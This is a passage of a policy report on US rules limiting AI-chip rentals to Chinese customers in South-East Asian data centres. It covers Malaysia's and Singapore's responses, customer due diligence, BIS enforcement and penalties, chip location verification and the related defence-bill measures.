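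Chinese developers may also start training models in China and running them abroad, reversing the "train abroad, infer at home" pattern that many of them had followed. AIAIAI.FYI attributes this prediction to SemiAnalysis, the research firm that published the article. The rule encourages the change because training a large model requires thousands of connected chips, which would exceed the limit at once, while a developer can serve users from several small, separate sites. The change would be difficult, however, because developers would have to train their models on Chinese or smuggled chips.

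### Malaysia's response and its permit rule

Malaysia said its data centres must comply with the US rules. On 18 November, the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said the rules would give investors "clear direction" and that Malaysia would inform all 117 approved data-centre projects once it knew the requirements, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). He also wanted the US to clarify how licensing would work and how the rules would affect services to third parties.

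Six days later the United States put Megaspeed and six related companies in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand on the Entity List. Mustaffa reports that in response, Malaysia's trade ministry had its investment agency tell operators not to host the seven companies, lease them space or provide them with services. This instruction went further than the American listing because it also covered the electricity, floor space and maintenance that keep existing servers running.

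Malaysia had already introduced its own control on 14 July 2025, when its trade ministry announced that anyone exporting, transshipping or moving high-performance American AI chips through the country needed a permit under the Strategic Trade Act 2010. The ministry used a clause covering goods that are not on Malaysia's list of strategic items, and required at least 30 days' notice. The announcement refers to chips "of US origin". Customs officers would normally treat a chip made in Taiwan as Taiwanese, but the ministry presumably meant to include Nvidia's Taiwanese-made chips, since the rule would have had little purpose without them.

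The permit gives Malaysian officials a legal reason to stop a shipment to China that no other Malaysian law forbids. It doesn't restrict renting, because rented chips stay in the country. Smugglers can still evade it by labelling AI servers as ordinary computers, unless customs officers open the boxes. It could also slow legitimate sales, since a Johor operator sending unwanted B300s to a buyer in Texas would need a Malaysian permit even though BIS requires no licence for goods entering the United States.

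Johari said that Malaysia had not received evidence that data-centre tenants had re-exported chips in violation of American rules, and asked to see the shipping manifests. This request is reasonable before a prosecution but too demanding as a test of whether smuggling occurs, because the manifest for a smuggled server is likely to be false.

### Singapore, the other listed countries and China

Singapore's response was more guarded. On the day of the announcement, two ministries said they were studying the measure, talking to affected companies and discussing "trusted access for Singapore companies" with the American authorities (Garekar, 2026, *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*). They did not explain what trusted access would involve, but one model is the American list of approved recipients in the United Arab Emirates. The ministries added that Singapore did not condone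 companies using their links to the country to get around other countries' laws.

Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil face the same licence requirement but have different interests at stake. A Megaspeed affiliate in Thailand has been blacklisted, Indonesia has already lost Moonshot's contract, and TikTok plans a site in Ceará, Brazil. All three governments can ask for changes during the comment period or try to negotiate separate terms, as the Emirates did.

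China's Commerce Ministry warned on 17 November of unspecified countermeasures if the United States acted unilaterally, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said China would "do what is necessary" to protect its rights.

China's obvious means of pressure on the United States is to restore its suspended controls on rare earths, because American manufacturers depend on Chinese supplies. Doing so would probably lead the United States to restore the Affiliates Rule, which BIS has suspended only until 10 January 2027. China also has a law that lets its companies sue businesses that carry out foreign "discriminatory" measures against them. This could worry only operators with property or staff in China, such as a Singaporean company with offices in Shanghai.

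### Sovereignty, investment and the American reply

The sovereignty argument is that Washington can decide what leaves the United States but should not choose the customers of a Malaysian business that has already bought its machines. Data centres in Johor are on Malaysian land, are subject to Malaysian law, and often belong to companies with no American owners. Malaysia has not banned Chinese companies from renting computers, and in May 2024 its home minister told visiting US Treasury officials that the country recognised only sanctions imposed by the United Nations.

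Mustaffa reports that data centres and cloud computing accounted for RM123.5 billion, or 35.2%, of all the investment Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026. Wen (2026) points out in *US chip curbs put South-east Asia's data centre ambitions to the test* that South-East Asia appealed to investors partly because it was willing to do business with both powers. The new rules make it harder to deal with both, especially for local operators.

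The United States replies that a country may attach conditions to its own technology, and that buyers who dislike them can use other chips. The US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, told CNBC that the purpose was to close off "indirect access", citing smuggling through South-East Asia and remote use from data centres in other countries. *US moves to block China’s remote access to AI chips* (2026) quotes BIS as saying that it must keep sensitive technology from being "exploited in ways that threaten US national security".

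This reply is strongest for future shipments, since nobody has a right to buy Nvidia's next chip. It is weaker for machines that operators bought lawfully in 2025 and financed with leases to Chinese tenants, because BIS is changing the terms after the purchase while the operators' loans stay the same.

Malaysia has a financial incentive to comply. The United States was its largest foreign investor in the first nine months of 2026, at about RM60 billion, while China and Singapore invested around RM38 billion each. By refusing to cooperate, the Malaysian government would risk US investment, and possibly its future supply of chips, to protect a smaller amount of Chinese investment.

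### Finding out who the customer is

An operator can begin with the ownership papers that a careful exporter would request. It should get them directly from the company register where it can, because a tenant can forge an extract. The papers may still lead to a company in a place where outsiders cannot see who owns it. Singapore, for example, requires most companies to record anyone who controls more than 25% of them, but only government agencies can search the central register. American companies may be no more transparent, since in March 2025 the US Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States from a duty to report their owners to the government.

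The operator also has evidence that an exporter lacks, because it deals with the tenant every day. It can see who negotiated the contract, which account pays the bills, what language the engineers use in support requests and where they log in from. A tenant can hide its login locations with a virtual private network, which routes its traffic through another country, but disguising all of this evidence for years is harder.

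Suppose a developer in Shenzhen wants to rent 1,000 B300s in Osaka, more than four times the legal limit. A friend in Singapore sets up a company and holds all the shares, but privately agrees to follow the developer's instructions. The company rents the chips from a broker in Tokyo, which rents them from the operator. The register shows a Singaporean owner and no parent company. Every official document is genuine, but the customer is in substance Chinese because the developer controls it.

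The money is probably the weakest part of this disguise. Renting 1,000 B300s costs about $63 million a year at November's price. A new company with no products or revenue would need outside funding to pay for that, and an operator that asks for audited accounts or the source of funds has a good chance of noticing. A developer could make detection harder by using an established company with its own revenue.

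Resellers add to the difficulty because each business sees only part of the arrangement. When Speedmatrix reportedly ran chips for Alibaba in Johor, for example, the data centre belonged to a third company, the Malaysian conglomerate YTL, according to Tan. In an arrangement of this kind, the information is typically divided as follows:

| Business | What it normally knows | What it may not know |
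|---|---|---|
| Chip supplier | The buyer, the delivery address and the number of servers | Tenants who sign up later |
| Owner of the building | Its own tenant and how much electricity the servers use | Who uses the servers |
| Server operator | Its direct customer and how many chips are busy | The customer's hidden owners or its own customers |
| Reseller | Its client's contacts and payments | Who controls the client |
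| Bank | The names on the accounts and the sums paid | Which chips the payments are for |

An operator can reduce its risk by forbidding resale, or by allowing it only if the reseller names every large customer and lets the operator check them. Neither works against a reseller that lies, but a reseller that lies in writing can be prosecuted for it.

### How BIS would learn of a breach

BIS gets some information automatically, from licence applications and from the monthly reports that accompany the exemption for American companies. Neither covers an operator in Germany that never applied for a licence because it said it had no large Chinese customers.

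Trade statistics can reveal smuggling on a large scale. According to Nanos and colleagues, China records 75 times more server imports from Taiwan, by value, than Taiwan records exporting to China. They attribute this to China counting goods by where they were made, while Taiwan counts them by where it sent them. A server made in Taiwan and moved to China through Malaysia therefore appears only in the Chinese figures. The customs category also includes ordinary servers, which are legal to sell to China, but the servers from Indonesia and Malaysia had an average value of $350,000 to $450,000, far more than most ordinary servers cost.

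Nanos and colleagues estimate that the trade they could identify this way was worth about $11 billion or more in 2026. They infer convincingly that AI servers make up much of it, but an average price is not enough to work out the share. Investigators would also need more than customs data to identify a smuggler, and the data don't record remote users.

Officials can visit a site if the host government agrees. In 2025 BIS had one export control officer for all of South-East Asia and Australia. Counting servers and comparing their serial numbers with the sales records is a good way to find missing machines. To identify the users, an inspector would need customer contracts, payment records and logs showing which account used each chip. A foreign operator may refuse to hand these over, and local privacy law may support the refusal.

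BIS would therefore depend heavily on people with inside knowledge, such as former employees, competitors, banks and journalists' sources. It would also depend on other governments, and cooperation on the Megaspeed and server cases has been difficult. Garekar reports that Singapore's home affairs ministry said the US Justice Department and the FBI had done little to help its investigations despite repeated requests, especially over the American server maker Super Micro.

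### Staff and penalties

BIS is small for the job. Its budget for work on all controlled products was about $191 million in fiscal year 2025, less than a tenth of the price of ByteDance's planned cluster in Malaysia. The new rule will bring in more applications from five countries, and reviewers will have to study the tenants as well as the buyers.

For each violation, BIS can impose a civil fine of up to about $375,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, so an unlicensed sale of a $2.5 billion cluster could cost the seller $5 billion. Courts can also impose criminal fines of up to $1 million per violation and prison terms. Actual fines have been lower than the maximum. In 2023, for example, the disk-drive maker Seagate agreed to pay $300 million for selling Huawei about $1.1 billion worth of drives without licences.

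Seagate has a large American business, which made a settlement attractive. A small operator in Jakarta may have nothing in the United States for a court to seize. BIS's most useful sanction against such a company is to stop it from getting more chips. This works well if the company wants to grow, but does little to a front company whose owners planned to abandon it.

BIS may also struggle to prove a breach of the customer test outside the five listed countries. It would have to show that the supplier or operator had "knowledge" of the large Chinese customer, and a company that made serious checks but received convincing false documents would have a good defence. Bureaucracy Times notes that the rule leaves open how officials will measure success. The share of chips that inspectors can find at their recorded locations and the share of large tenants whose owners BIS can confirm would be better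 measures than the number of licences BIS refuses, since dishonest buyers do not apply.

### What chip location checks can show

A location check that builds on the ping times BIS suggested in January 2025 could help with the first half of that measure. The trusted server sends the chip a fresh random number, and the chip signs it with a secret digital key stored inside it, so the reply also shows which chip sent it. In December 2025, Nvidia announced software for checking its chips' locations, but made it optional for customers.

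The method suits the main smuggling route well. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Johor, so a chip in Shenzhen would take at least 26 milliseconds to answer a server in Johor. A reply within one millisecond would show that the chip was not in China. It would not show whether the chip was in Johor or Singapore, which are only about 25 kilometres apart, but both now need the same licence.

A smuggler can disconnect the chip so that it never responds. If hundreds of chips from one shipment stop responding in the same week, that is still useful evidence. One unresponsive chip means little, because chips break and operators switch them off for maintenance. The check also works only after delivery, when a smuggler may already have moved the servers.

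A location check cannot identify who is using a chip. If ByteDance rents a cluster in Malaysia, the check will correctly place every chip in Malaysia, whether the user is ByteDance or a local hospital. A user's internet address is also weak evidence, since an engineer in China can connect through a computer in Singapore. The address would not settle the legal question anyway, because the rule depends on where the customer and its ultimate parent are headquartered, not where its engineers are.

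Officials could combine operators' reports on their customers with location checks. An operator would report which chips each large customer uses, and the location check would confirm that those chips are at the site. BIS could then add up each customer's TPP and look for chips the operator had left out. It would still have to verify the customers' names and owners by ordinary investigation.

### The annual defence bill

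Congress may soon make some form of chip verification compulsory. The House text of the annual defence bill includes the Chip Security Act and two other export-control bills, the AI Overwatch Act and the Match Act, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026), which summarises a Bloomberg report of 8 December. As introduced in May 2025, the Chip Security Act would require location verification on advanced chips before export and require exporters to tell BIS about credible signs of diversion or tampering. These requirements would be much more useful for finding missing chips than for identifying hidden tenants in data centres.

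*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the AI Overwatch Act would stop Nvidia and other companies from selling Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. BIS already refuses such sales by default, so the immediate change would be small. But BIS can change its own policy at any time, as it did for the H200 in January 2026, while a statutory ban would bind it until the ban expired or Congress changed the law. The Match Act concerns chipmaking machines, so it affects China's ability to replace the foreign computing power it loses.

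The three measures have a good chance of passing because they are attached to the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), which authorises military spending. Congress has passed such a bill every year for more than half a century. On 3 December, Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to add the measures. They do not include the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS control the rental itself. On 8 December, Bloomberg reported that Congress was on track to pass the new controls within days. They will become law only if both chambers approve the same text and the president signs it, or if Congress overrides a veto.
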